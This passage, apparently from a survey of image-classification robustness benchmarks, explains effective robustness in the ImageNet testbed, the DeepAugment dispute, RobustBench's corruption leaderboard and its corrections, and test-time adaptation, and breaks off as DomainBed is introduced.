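With results for so many models, the authors could ask how much shifted accuracy to expect at a given standard accuracy. They write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the baseline fit predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its actual shifted accuracy minus this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

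A positive value means that the model does better under the shift than ordinary models of the same standard accuracy.

To find $\beta$, the authors plot the standard models with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a straight line. They first convert both accuracies with the logit function:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The baseline fit then has the form

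$$\operatorname{logit}\big(\beta(x)\big) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

where the data determine $a$ and $b$. The logit scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% covers about 18 times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%, which makes some sense because it halves the remaining errors. The scale also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues' straight line on ordinary axes would predict a negative ImageNetV2 accuracy for any model below about 18% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale mainly because it gave the best linear fits.

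Suppose, as an invented example, that the fit for some test set is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted}) = \operatorname{logit}(\text{standard}) - 0.6.$$

Model A has a standard accuracy of 76%. The logit of that accuracy is $\ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15$, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.55, which converts back to a predicted shifted accuracy of 63.5%. Model B has a standard accuracy of 85%, and the same steps predict 75.7%.

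| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 66% | 63.5% | +2.5 points |
| B | 85% | 75% | 75.7% | −0.7 points |

This fit predicts a loss of 12.5 points for model A, at 76% standard accuracy, and 9.3 points for model B, at 85%. Both models lose 10 points under the shift, so model A loses less than expected and model B slightly more, although they look equally robust if only the raw drops are compared. Model B is still more accurate on the shifted images, but effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method did anything beyond raising standard accuracy.

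A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Suppose that model A began as an ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy and the 68.7% shifted accuracy that the fit predicts. An intervention then lowered these to 76% and 66%. Its effective robustness rose from zero to 2.5 points, yet it now classifies fewer shifted images correctly than before. To catch such cases, the authors define relative robustness as the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

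$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

In this example it is −2.7 points. Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. They found few models that meet this condition, and none that score high on both.

### Results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames

Standard accuracy closely predicts shifted accuracy for the standard models. Taori and colleagues report r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a fitted line explains, as 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors and 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust anchors. They attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust mainly to categories that match ImageNet's poorly. The video sets are also small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

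Most robustness interventions left models close to the line. Training on more data was the main exception, but its effects were small and inconsistent. These are some of the results on ImageNetV2:

| Model | Additional training data | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x32d) | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.5 points |
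| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million Google images | 88.3% | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 points |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 points |

With this gain, EfficientNet-L2's accuracy drops by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. All five BiT-M models, which Google trained on the full ImageNet collection, fall below the line. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the authors suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may also matter.

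In the paper's results table, standard models with higher standard accuracy than ResNet-50 range from −0.9 to +0.5 points of effective robustness. The best models trained on more data are only slightly outside this range. High effective robustness also doesn't guarantee high shifted accuracy. The ResNet-152 at the top of the table has a standard accuracy about two points below that of an ordinary ResNet-152. If shifted accuracy changes with standard accuracy at roughly the rate Recht and colleagues measured, the top model should also score slightly lower than the ordinary one on ImageNetV2.

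To test the effect of data directly, the authors then trained ResNet-50s on between one half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but moved the models along the line, leaving effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged. These experiments only cover random reductions of ImageNet, so they can't rule out a benefit from data that is more varied than ImageNet, or one that appears only in much larger collections.

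Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an adversarial attack has altered, had a larger effect on video. In comparisons of worst-frame accuracy with anchor accuracy, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Small changes between frames reduced their accuracy less than that of ordinary models with the same anchor accuracy.

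Adversarial training makes models less accurate overall. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the testbed has a standard accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Among ResNet-50s, the average relative robustness of adversarially trained models was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary ResNet-50 would usually be more accurate on these videos. EfficientNet-L2 was an exception among the models trained on more data, combining high accuracy with an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

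### The bend in the ImageNet-A results

The authors fit two lines to the ImageNet-A results, one below ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy and one above it, because a single line fits poorly. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to random guessing. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

The bend in the ImageNet-A trend comes from keeping only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker networks that make similar mistakes also fail on nearly all of these images. Somewhat better networks make different mistakes, so accuracy rises quickly beyond ResNet-50. Robustness interventions made little difference on ImageNet-A. On the other natural test sets, accuracy drops less at first, but newer models also close the gap more slowly.

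Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language processing, a multiple-choice test of common sense called Swag, whose creators filtered its questions against existing models. When they released it, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model called BERT scored 86%. A test made hard by filtering against particular models can be much easier for later ones.

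### Do corruption scores predict natural robustness?

Researchers can generate corrupted images easily, whereas collecting and checking new photographs takes a lot of work. Corruption scores would therefore be convenient if they predicted performance on natural shifts. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested this by correlating models' effective robustness on corruptions with their effective robustness on natural test sets. The analysis left out the standard models, which define the baseline. The paper repeated the analysis for adversarial attacks.

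| Natural test set | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust anchors | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Effective robustness on corruptions has a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explains about 6% of the variation. For example, training one ResNet-50 with two image-altering methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised its average accuracy on corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points. The correlations are considerably higher on the video anchors, so the relationship is not equally weak for all natural shifts.

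Gu and colleagues had earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy on colour corruptions. After controlling for standard accuracy, Taori and colleagues found corresponding correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5 in the testbed. They offer two explanations for the difference. First, more accurate models tend to do better on both tests, which produces a correlation even if neither kind of robustness affects the other. Second, Gu and colleagues used less carefully cleaned video frames.

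Some individual corruptions predict natural robustness better than the average does. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 has a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on the saved brightness images, and 0.34 with effective robustness on brightness images computed in memory. But the ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, about the same as the authors' ordinary ResNet-50 at −0.4.

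Training on changes in colour saturation gave a similar result on video. The ordinary network lost 12% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, and the specially trained one lost 1%. But the training barely helped with the natural shift in the video robustness test, where the ordinary network lost 19% and the specially trained one lost 18%.

YTBB-Robust provides some counterexamples. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the anchor frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Both networks also had positive effective robustness. The gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural test sets. The maintainers later found a bug in the YTBB-Robust evaluation, so the original figures may be inaccurate.

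### The dispute over DeepAugment and ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues challenged the claim, made in the early manuscript by Taori and colleagues, that synthetic methods do not help with natural shifts. Their main evidence was DeepAugment, a new way of altering training images. It passes an image through a neural network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, and randomly disturbs the network's internal calculations so that the picture comes out distorted but still shows the same object. They also tested AugMix, which combines simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours.

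The table gives ResNet-50's error rates on ImageNet-R and on ordinary images of the same 200 classes.

| Training | Ordinary images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| More data (ImageNet-21K) | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points without improving standard accuracy. Ten times more labelled data reduced that error by only 1.1 points. The same combination lowered the error on naturally blurry photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%. These results show that training on synthetic alterations can help with natural shifts.

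Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to the testbed and confirmed the effect. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101. But they found that it did not provide effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

DeepAugment was also not the most effective approach on ImageNet-R. Some models trained on more data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Both research groups warn that the Instagram photographs used to train several of these models may contain cartoons, toys and other renditions, which would make ImageNet-R less of a shift for them. Among models trained only on ImageNet, one that combined adversarial training with layers for removing noise had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. Adversarial training alone does not reliably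 help with renditions, since an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments did worse than the baseline, with an error of 68.6%.

The correlation between corruption scores and performance on ImageNet-R depends on which models are included. It is 0.35 across all non-standard models and 0.76 across models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training. In the latter group, a method that helps with corruptions usually helps with renditions too.

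The two papers disagree mainly about how far to generalize from the results. Hendrycks and colleagues show that a synthetic method can help with a natural shift, especially one that changes texture. Taori and colleagues show that an average corruption score poorly predicts performance on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. These findings are compatible, and Hendrycks and colleagues also found natural shifts that DeepAugment did not help with. For a classifier trained on images of North American shopfronts, it raised the error on French shopfronts from 56.7% to 59.1%. They concluded that no single number can describe a model's robustness.

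Taori and colleagues reported "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural robustness in their July 2020 abstract, but changed this to "often little to no transfer" in the final version. Hendrycks and colleagues also revised their wording. In a later version, they describe the opposing view as doubt about how widely conclusions from synthetic tests apply, which is closer to what the testbed results support.

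### What the NeurIPS reviewers questioned

One NeurIPS reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper objected that the study relied too heavily on ImageNet. The reviewer argued that ImageNet's careful curation limits its natural variation, so conclusions about natural shift need a wider range of datasets. Another reviewer replied that using ImageNet was standard practice, which explains the choice but doesn't answer the objection. The testbed has no medical scans or satellite images, for example, and a trend among ImageNet classifiers may not hold for such images. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets cover only a few of the possible natural shifts.

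The second reviewer strongly supported publication but disliked using ImageNetV2 as the main example, because Engstrom and colleagues had attributed most of the accuracy drop on it to the way the dataset was built. The authors cited a study in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images about equally well, which suggests that the new images are not simply harder. The reviewer found this partly persuasive but still considered ObjectNet a better example.

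A third reviewer questioned the baseline fit. The paper showed that robustness measures should control for standard accuracy, but not that a line on logit axes was the best way to do it. ImageNet-A had already needed two lines, and the paper did not explain what to do if a future test set followed another pattern. The supportive reviewer thought that later researchers could examine their own data, and that a test set that broke the trend might be especially interesting.

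The third reviewer also asked how to choose the starting model for relative robustness. The choice is obvious when someone trains ResNet-50 in a new way, because the ordinary ResNet-50 is available for comparison. A new network design has no such counterpart, so its relative robustness could be positive or negative depending on which older network the researcher picks.

### Corrections and maintenance

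On 29 July 2021, the maintainers reported a bug that had made the testbed's standard accuracies for ObjectNet's classes about 1% too low. The bug did not affect scores on ObjectNet itself, so it made the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet look about one point too small for every model. The maintainers corrected the code and the stored results.

The bug probably had little effect on effective robustness. If correcting it raises every model's standard accuracy by about the same amount, the baseline fit moves with them and each model stays about as far from it as before. Mixing old and new results is riskier, because a researcher who measured a new model with the corrected code but kept the old baseline fit would overestimate the model's expected accuracy under distribution shift and so underestimate its effective robustness.

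On 13 August 2021, the maintainers fixed another bug, which had produced erratic scores for some models on YTBB-Robust and on the matching ImageNet classes. Because the bug affected only some models, it could have changed their ranking as well as their scores. It may also have contributed to the loose fit on YTBB-Robust, which the paper had attributed to mismatched categories and a small test set.

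Because the code was shared, both mistakes reached everyone who used the affected results, but the maintainers could also correct them in one place. Papers that had already copied the old numbers did not change, so anyone comparing published ObjectNet or YTBB-Robust results needs to know whether those results predate the corrections.

The maintainers also added linear models, random forests and other low-accuracy classifiers in July 2021, for a later study of the linear trend. Activity has largely stopped since then. Ecosyste.ms' *imagenet-testbed*, a page in an index of open-source software, lists the last change to the repository as 5 August 2023. At the index's last check, in November 2024, the repository was still open, with two unresolved issues and seven forks (copies made by other users).

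The stored results remain useful without running the code, which is harder because the instructions call for Python 3.7 and, on graphics processors, CUDA 10.2, both old versions. The database also contains results for a few models that the public code cannot load, so other researchers can reanalyse those predictions but cannot test the same models on a new dataset.

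## The RobustBench leaderboard for common corruptions (2020 to now)

RobustBench is a group of public leaderboards with shared evaluation code and a model zoo, a collection of trained models that load through one interface. Researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University started it in 2020. Unlike the ImageNet testbed, which stores results for others to analyse, RobustBench ranks models, and its maintainers rerun the test themselves before vouching for a score.

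RobustBench mainly covers adversarial attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that many published defences looked stronger than they were, because an attack can fail for technical reasons that have little to do with robustness. One paper reported that its network still classified 52.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test, cut this to 18.5%, and a simple follow-up attack cut it to 7.4%.

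RobustBench added its common-corruptions track slightly after its adversarial leaderboards. An early version of the project's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has entries up to November 2020. It includes two adversarial leaderboards and a plan to add other kinds of image change. By 2021, RobustBench had corruption leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Together they held 26 of the project's 127 entries.

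### How a model gets onto the leaderboard

To enter a model, a researcher first runs the project's benchmark function on it. The function returns the model's standard accuracy and its accuracy on corrupted images, and can write both to a file. The researcher adds the other details by hand, including the paper, the architecture and whether training used additional data, then submits everything through a form on the project's GitHub page.

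The model must come with a public paper, though a preprint is enough. The researcher must also share the checkpoint (the file of trained weights) so that the maintainers can repeat the evaluation independently. The maintainers run every verified model through the same code, which removes one of the main problems with copied baselines.

Researchers who don't want to publish their weights can email them to the maintainers. Croce and colleagues also accept some entries temporarily without a checkpoint if the researchers have run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark these entries as "unverified" and may remove them if no checkpoint arrives. The paper describes this exception only for adversarial entries and gives no equivalent for corruption entries, which aren't evaluated with AutoAttack.

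The leaderboard also shows which models used extra training data, because extra data tends to raise both standard and robust accuracy. It ranks these models together with the others. In 2021, the top model on the CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard was the only one of the top five that had used extra data.

Adding a model to the model zoo is optional. Users can download and load a model from the zoo, including any normalization it needs, with two lines of code, and automatic tests compare its standard accuracy with the recorded value. In 2021 the zoo took up about 24 GB, on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month.

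### How the maintainers compute the score

The corruption score is an ordinary average. If $a_{c,s}$ is a model's top-1 accuracy on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its score is

$$A = \frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} a_{c,s}$$

The average gives every corruption and severity the same weight, and higher is better. The tables in the documentation for the RobustBench software package, also by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, show this average beside standard accuracy. They have no column for mean corruption error (mCE), which can rank the same models differently. The ImageNet table includes AlexNet, with an average of 21.1%, so a user could run the zoo's models and calculate mCE from their results on each corruption.

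On CIFAR-10, the documented command uses all 10,000 test images, which makes 750,000 corrupted images. On ImageNet, the maintainers use a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, which makes 375,000. They chose a sample because adversarial attacks are slow. In their timings, AutoAttack took 1.6 hours on the ImageNet sample for ResNet-18, a small network, and up to 15.1 hours on CIFAR-10 for larger networks. The corruption track uses the same 5,000 ImageNet images as the adversarial track, although the full set would have been much more practical for corruptions than for attacks because a corruption test needs only one prediction per image.

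The sample is large enough to separate most of the models, especially as the leaderboard tests them all on the same images. But the third and fourth models in the current ImageNet table score 53.28% and 52.90%, and a different sample could plausibly reverse their order.

The leaderboard uses the released files for both datasets, so the ImageNet-C score includes the effects of JPEG compression. The ImageNet-C instructions, in a copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the saved JPEGs rather than computing corruptions in memory, because the saved files are the same for everyone.

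Preprocessing is less uniform because Croce and colleagues let each ImageNet model use its own resolution and cropping, which they treat as design choices, like the architecture. They found that different versions of PyTorch, the software that runs the models, and its image library could change a model's standard accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspected that small differences in how the library resizes images were the cause, and used fixed versions of both for the 2021 evaluation.

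### The preprocessing error corrected in 2022

The evaluation itself had a larger problem. ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224 pixels, the size that most of the listed networks take. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged them to 256 pixels and then cropped the central 224, as is usual for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The network therefore received a slightly magnified picture of only the central 196 by 196 pixels of the original, about 77% of its area.

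The maintainers removed the unnecessary step and reported that the top two models had changed places. The effect on the others is visible if the 2021 paper's scores are set beside those in the current package. These are average accuracies on ImageNet-C, in per cent:

| Model | 2021 paper | Current package | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from the paper that introduced ImageNet-R | 51.61 | 52.90 | +1.29 |
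| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 46.91 | 49.33 | +2.42 |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images | 44.48 | 45.76 | +1.28 |
| The same, then further training on ordinary images | 40.77 | 42.00 | +1.23 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 38.12 | 39.48 | +1.36 |
| ResNet-50, stylized images only | 37.95 | 39.92 | +1.97 |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 34.60 | 36.09 | +1.49 |

Software versions may account for a little of the change, but all seven scores rose by more than a point. The ordinary ResNet-50 now scores close to the 39.2% reported in the 2020 paper on noise training, which suggests that the new procedure matches common practice better.

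The correction also reversed the order of the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained only on stylized images. The latter now scores slightly higher on corrupted images, although its standard accuracy is 60.1%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. Adding a new result to the 2021 table would therefore give the new model an advantage of one to two points.

Like the ObjectNet bug in the testbed, the mistake affected every entry, but the maintainers had the checkpoints and could rerun the models.

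### The standings and their age

The table compares the 2021 leaderboards with the corruption tables in version 1.1.1 of the package. The package lists only models in the zoo, and according to its documentation, the full leaderboards contain a few more, so the model counts aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset | Leaderboard entries, 2021 | Model zoo entries, version 1.1.1 | Best average, 2021 | Best average, version 1.1.1 |
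|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 17 | 92.17% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 12 | 65.14% | 71.08% |
| ImageNet | 7 | 12 | 51.61% | 67.55% |

Five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard in 2021, including the top one, were not in the model zoo, and they don't appear in the package's table. If they are still on the leaderboard, it has at least 22 entries and the 2021 leader is second.

The best model in the zoo on both CIFAR datasets is a WideResNet-18-2 from a 2021 paper on compressing networks. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.56%, and corruption lowers this by less than four percentage points on average. An ordinary WideResNet on the same leaderboard drops from 94.78% to 73.46%. The leading models' accuracy on corrupted images is so close to their standard accuracy that the CIFAR-10 track has little room left to distinguish between them.

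The ImageNet leader is DeiT-B, a transformer from a 2022 paper. Transformers are networks that split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The smaller DeiT-S is second with 62.91%, and the best ResNet-50 is third with 53.28%. The top score has risen by about 16 points since 2021, but this overstates the progress in training methods. The preprocessing correction alone raised the 2021 leader's score by 1.3 points, and the new leader is a different kind of network whose standard accuracy is 4.5 points higher. RobustBench reports standard accuracy but doesn't fit a baseline to it, so readers can't tell from the ranking how much of a model's score is effective robustness.

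The ImageNet-C documentation indexed by Ecosyste.ms includes an older leaderboard that ranks methods by mCE and accepts only ResNet-50s trained on the usual ImageNet training set and tested at 224 pixels. These restrictions make training methods easier to compare than on RobustBench, but they exclude newer architectures. RobustBench is more useful for choosing a model to download.

The corruption track has aged, which makes it less useful for both purposes. None of its models in the package comes from a paper later than 2022, whereas the adversarial tables include papers from 2024. The software has been updated more recently. An Ecosyste.ms repository record from August 2025 dates the last code change to 31 March 2025 and lists the project as still open.

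Papers With Code 2's *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, an index of published results, lists an accuracy of 73.6% for FAN-L-Hybrid, a network from April 2022 trained on a larger version of ImageNet. That is six points above DeiT-B's score on RobustBench. RobustBench doesn't list FAN-L-Hybrid, so the two scores may come from different procedures, but the top RobustBench entry is clearly not a reliable guide to the best known result.

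### Entry restrictions written for adversarial attacks

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero. A gradient describes how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.
- Their output is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same answer.
- They don't run an optimization loop while classifying an image.

Each condition makes adversarial attacks easier to standardize. Most strong attacks follow the gradient to find the pixel changes that do the most damage. A network that rounds its inputs coarsely can have a gradient of zero almost everywhere without being robust. Random outputs make the gradient noisy. An optimization loop makes it very slow or difficult to calculate, so each such defence would need its own attack.

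Corruption tests have no attacker. The images are already corrupted, so the evaluator can count correct answers without needing a gradient. A randomized classifier would score slightly differently on each run, but the maintainers could average several runs. An optimization loop in the classifier would slow the test, with no risk of hiding a weakness from an attack.

Even so, the restrictions as written apply to the corruption track. The paper applies them to all new entries, with no exception for corruptions, and the current documentation also states them for the whole benchmark. The paper says that the restrictions could discourage some lines of research and that they will be lifted once reliable tests exist for the excluded defences. A reliable test for corruptions already existed, so on this track the restrictions exclude methods without making the scores more trustworthy.

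### Test-time adaptation

The main methods affected are forms of test-time adaptation, which update a model on the unlabelled test images during the evaluation. A simple version changes only batch normalization, a step inside many networks that rescales each internal value $z$:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network uses the mean and variance from its training images. Fog or noise changes the typical internal values, so the stored mean and variance no longer match them. The adapted network instead uses the mean and variance from a set of corrupted test images, which requires no labels or retraining.

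*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* reports that this adaptation helped all 25 models tested. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, almost twice the reduction achieved earlier by training on stylized images.

The paper argues that ImageNet-C therefore underestimates robustness in many applications, though not all. The argument applies to a camera on a foggy road, for example, because it records many images with the same fog, which a system could use to adapt. A website that receives a blurry photograph from one user and a dark one from the next has no such set, so the unadapted score that RobustBench reports is more relevant there.

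The number of available images also affects the result. In HyperAI's table of published scores, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation On Imagenet C*, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 65.0 when it adapts on eight images and 62.2 with full adaptation. Methods that also train the network on its own predictions reach 51.6 and 50.5. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reaches 48.4 after adapting on eight images, so robust training and adaptation can be combined.

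RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers that contain an optimization loop, and so exclude methods that train on the test images. Batch-normalization adaptation calculates averages without optimizing anything, but it doesn't fit Croce and colleagues' definition of a classifier as a function that takes one image and returns a score for each class, because an adapted network's answer also depends on the other images in its batch. Croce and colleagues list a standard evaluation for defences with test-time adaptation as a possible future project, and the current package has no separate track for such defences.

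Researchers who study adaptation therefore set their own rules for testing on the same ImageNet-C images. They decide how many images the model receives at once, the order of the corruptions, and whether to reset the model between corruptions. Wizwand's *ImageNet-C*, another index of results, has separate lists for several of these settings. In the episodic setting, the evaluator resets the model after each short episode, often a single image or batch. In the continual setting, the model keeps its changes from one corruption to the next, so a bad update can harm all later predictions.

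Both of these lists use only severity 5, and another uses only severity 3. RobustBench averages over all five severities, so a severity-5 score will normally look worse than a RobustBench score for the same model. A reader can't tell from the name "ImageNet-C" which test a paper used. Most of the early disagreements over file formats and averaging have returned in this area, and papers now also differ in batch size and image order.

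The maintainers could add a common track for adaptation, but they would have to fix the order of the images, the batch size and the reset rule, and run each submission under those conditions. They would probably also need more than one ranking, because the best method for a steady stream of foggy images may do badly when the corruption keeps changing.

### ImageNet-3DCC

In May 2022 the maintainers added ImageNet-3DCC (3D Common Corruptions) to the ImageNet track. The EPFL group that made ImageNet-3DCC announced the addition that month on its project page, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*.

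Most ImageNet-C corruptions are applied as if the photograph were a flat surface. Defocus blur, for example, affects a nearby dog and a distant hill equally, whereas a real camera focused on the dog would blur only the hill. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* uses the geometry of the scene, so the strength of an effect can vary with distance. ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so the geometry has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can make a corruption less realistic.

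ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions at five severities:

- focus on near objects and focus on far objects
- motion blur from a camera moving sideways or vertically, and from one moving forwards or backwards
- fog that takes the scene's depth into account
- camera flash and low light
- sensor noise
- reduced colour depth
- bit errors and two forms of video compression

Several of these distortions, especially the ones that come from video files, have no close equivalent in ImageNet-C. If a model does much worse on this dataset than on ImageNet-C, the cause could be either the new distortions or the more realistic versions of old ones.

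According to *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, the new images expose weaknesses in recent robust models that the older corruptions miss. The RobustBench maintainers say they also added them because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C after years of use. The entry rules don't include ImageNet-C's request to keep the test corruptions out of training, and the identifier of one CIFAR-10 entry suggests training on Gaussian noise.

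Adding ImageNet-3DCC has had limited influence on the ranking. The maintainers still sort the leaderboard by ImageNet-C, so a model that improved only on ImageNet-3DCC would not rise. The package's table gives corruption scores only for ImageNet-C. To get an ImageNet-3DCC result from the package, users have to download the images and run a supplied script on the same number of photographs, 5,000.

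### What a single average hides

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet models for a benchmark called ARES-Bench. They report mCE for ImageNet-C, and they also plot each model's accuracy at each severity. For a given severity $s$, the height of this curve is

$$a(s) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} a_{c,s}$$

The RobustBench score is the average of the curve's five points, so two models with very different curves can have the same score. For example, model A's accuracy might fall from 80% to 70, 60, 50 and 40% as severity increases, while model B's falls from 70% to 65, 60, 55 and 50%. Both average 60%, so they would tie on the leaderboard, even though model A is better for mild corruption and model B is better for severe corruption.

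Liu and colleagues had good reason to look for such cases, because they occur in adversarial tests. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than older networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the studies' use of different attack strengths. Their own results include a similar reversal. When the attack may change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255, one adversarially trained ResNet-152 is 46.7% accurate and another is 41.0% accurate. When the limit is 8, the second network, which was trained on attacks with a limit of 16, is more accurate than the first.

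Liu and colleagues found that the models' relative performance on common corruptions was highly consistent from mild to severe corruption. This supports RobustBench's use of one average across severities, at least for choosing between models as different as those in the study.

But their curves average over all 15 corruptions, which can hide reversals. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, the noise-trained network beat the ordinary one on the saved files of mild fog but lost to it on severe fog. The overall curves would show little of this, because fog accounts for only a fifteenth of each point.

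An even clearer example comes from RobustBench's documentation, where an ordinary network has an accuracy of 74.4% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the thickest fog, and three adversarially trained networks have 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training still helps on CIFAR-10 when accuracy is averaged over all corruptions. One adversarially trained network in the table averages 88.2%, almost 15 points more than the ordinary network. Someone who uses the leaderboard to choose a classifier for a foggy environment could therefore pick the wrong one. The evaluation code can save the accuracy for every corruption and severity, which would be a better guide than the ranking.

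The benefit of adversarial training doesn't carry over reliably to ImageNet. The adversarially trained WideResNet in RobustBench's ImageNet table scores 3.4 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their models. Adversarial training worsened ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 84.7, but slightly improved that of the transformer ViT-B, from 65.7 to 63.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned early on about applying small-image results to larger images, and their warning evidently holds for adversarial training too.

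ARES-Bench also covers models that RobustBench's corruption track lacks. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection lowered the mCE of ViT-L, a large transformer, from 64.6 to 34.7, the best result in the study. RobustBench later added four of the study's adversarially trained networks to its adversarial leaderboard, where one ranks second in the current package. Its ImageNet corruption table still has no models from the study and none pre-trained on the larger collection.

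## Model selection rules in DomainBed and WILDS (2020–2022)

The ImageNet testbed and RobustBench test finished models, so they can't control how developers trained them. Developers usually train many versions of a network with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and save several checkpoints of each. Model selection means choosing which version and checkpoint to report, and which data to base that choice on.

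Developers who make this choice on the shifted test images will report too high a score, because they have picked the version that happens to suit those images. Nobody could do that for a shift that hasn't occurred yet. ImageNet has a related weakness. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that the labels of its official test set are not public, so papers report accuracy on the validation set, which makes the evaluation less trustworthy. Recht and colleagues found little sign that tuning on those images had distorted the ranking of ImageNet models, but a method with a claimed gain of one or two points of accuracy under distribution shift needs stricter rules.

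DomainBed and WILDS, both from 2020, standardize training and model selection as well as testing. They supply labelled training data from several domains. A domain is a set of examples collected under similar conditions, such as the tissue slides from one hospital or the photographs from one camera. In domain generalization, a researcher trains a model on some domains and tests it on a domain it was not trained on.

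### How DomainBed trains and tunes

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers on domain generalization used different datasets, networks and selection rules, and that some didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters. Their testbed, DomainBed, covers seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Domains |
|---|---|
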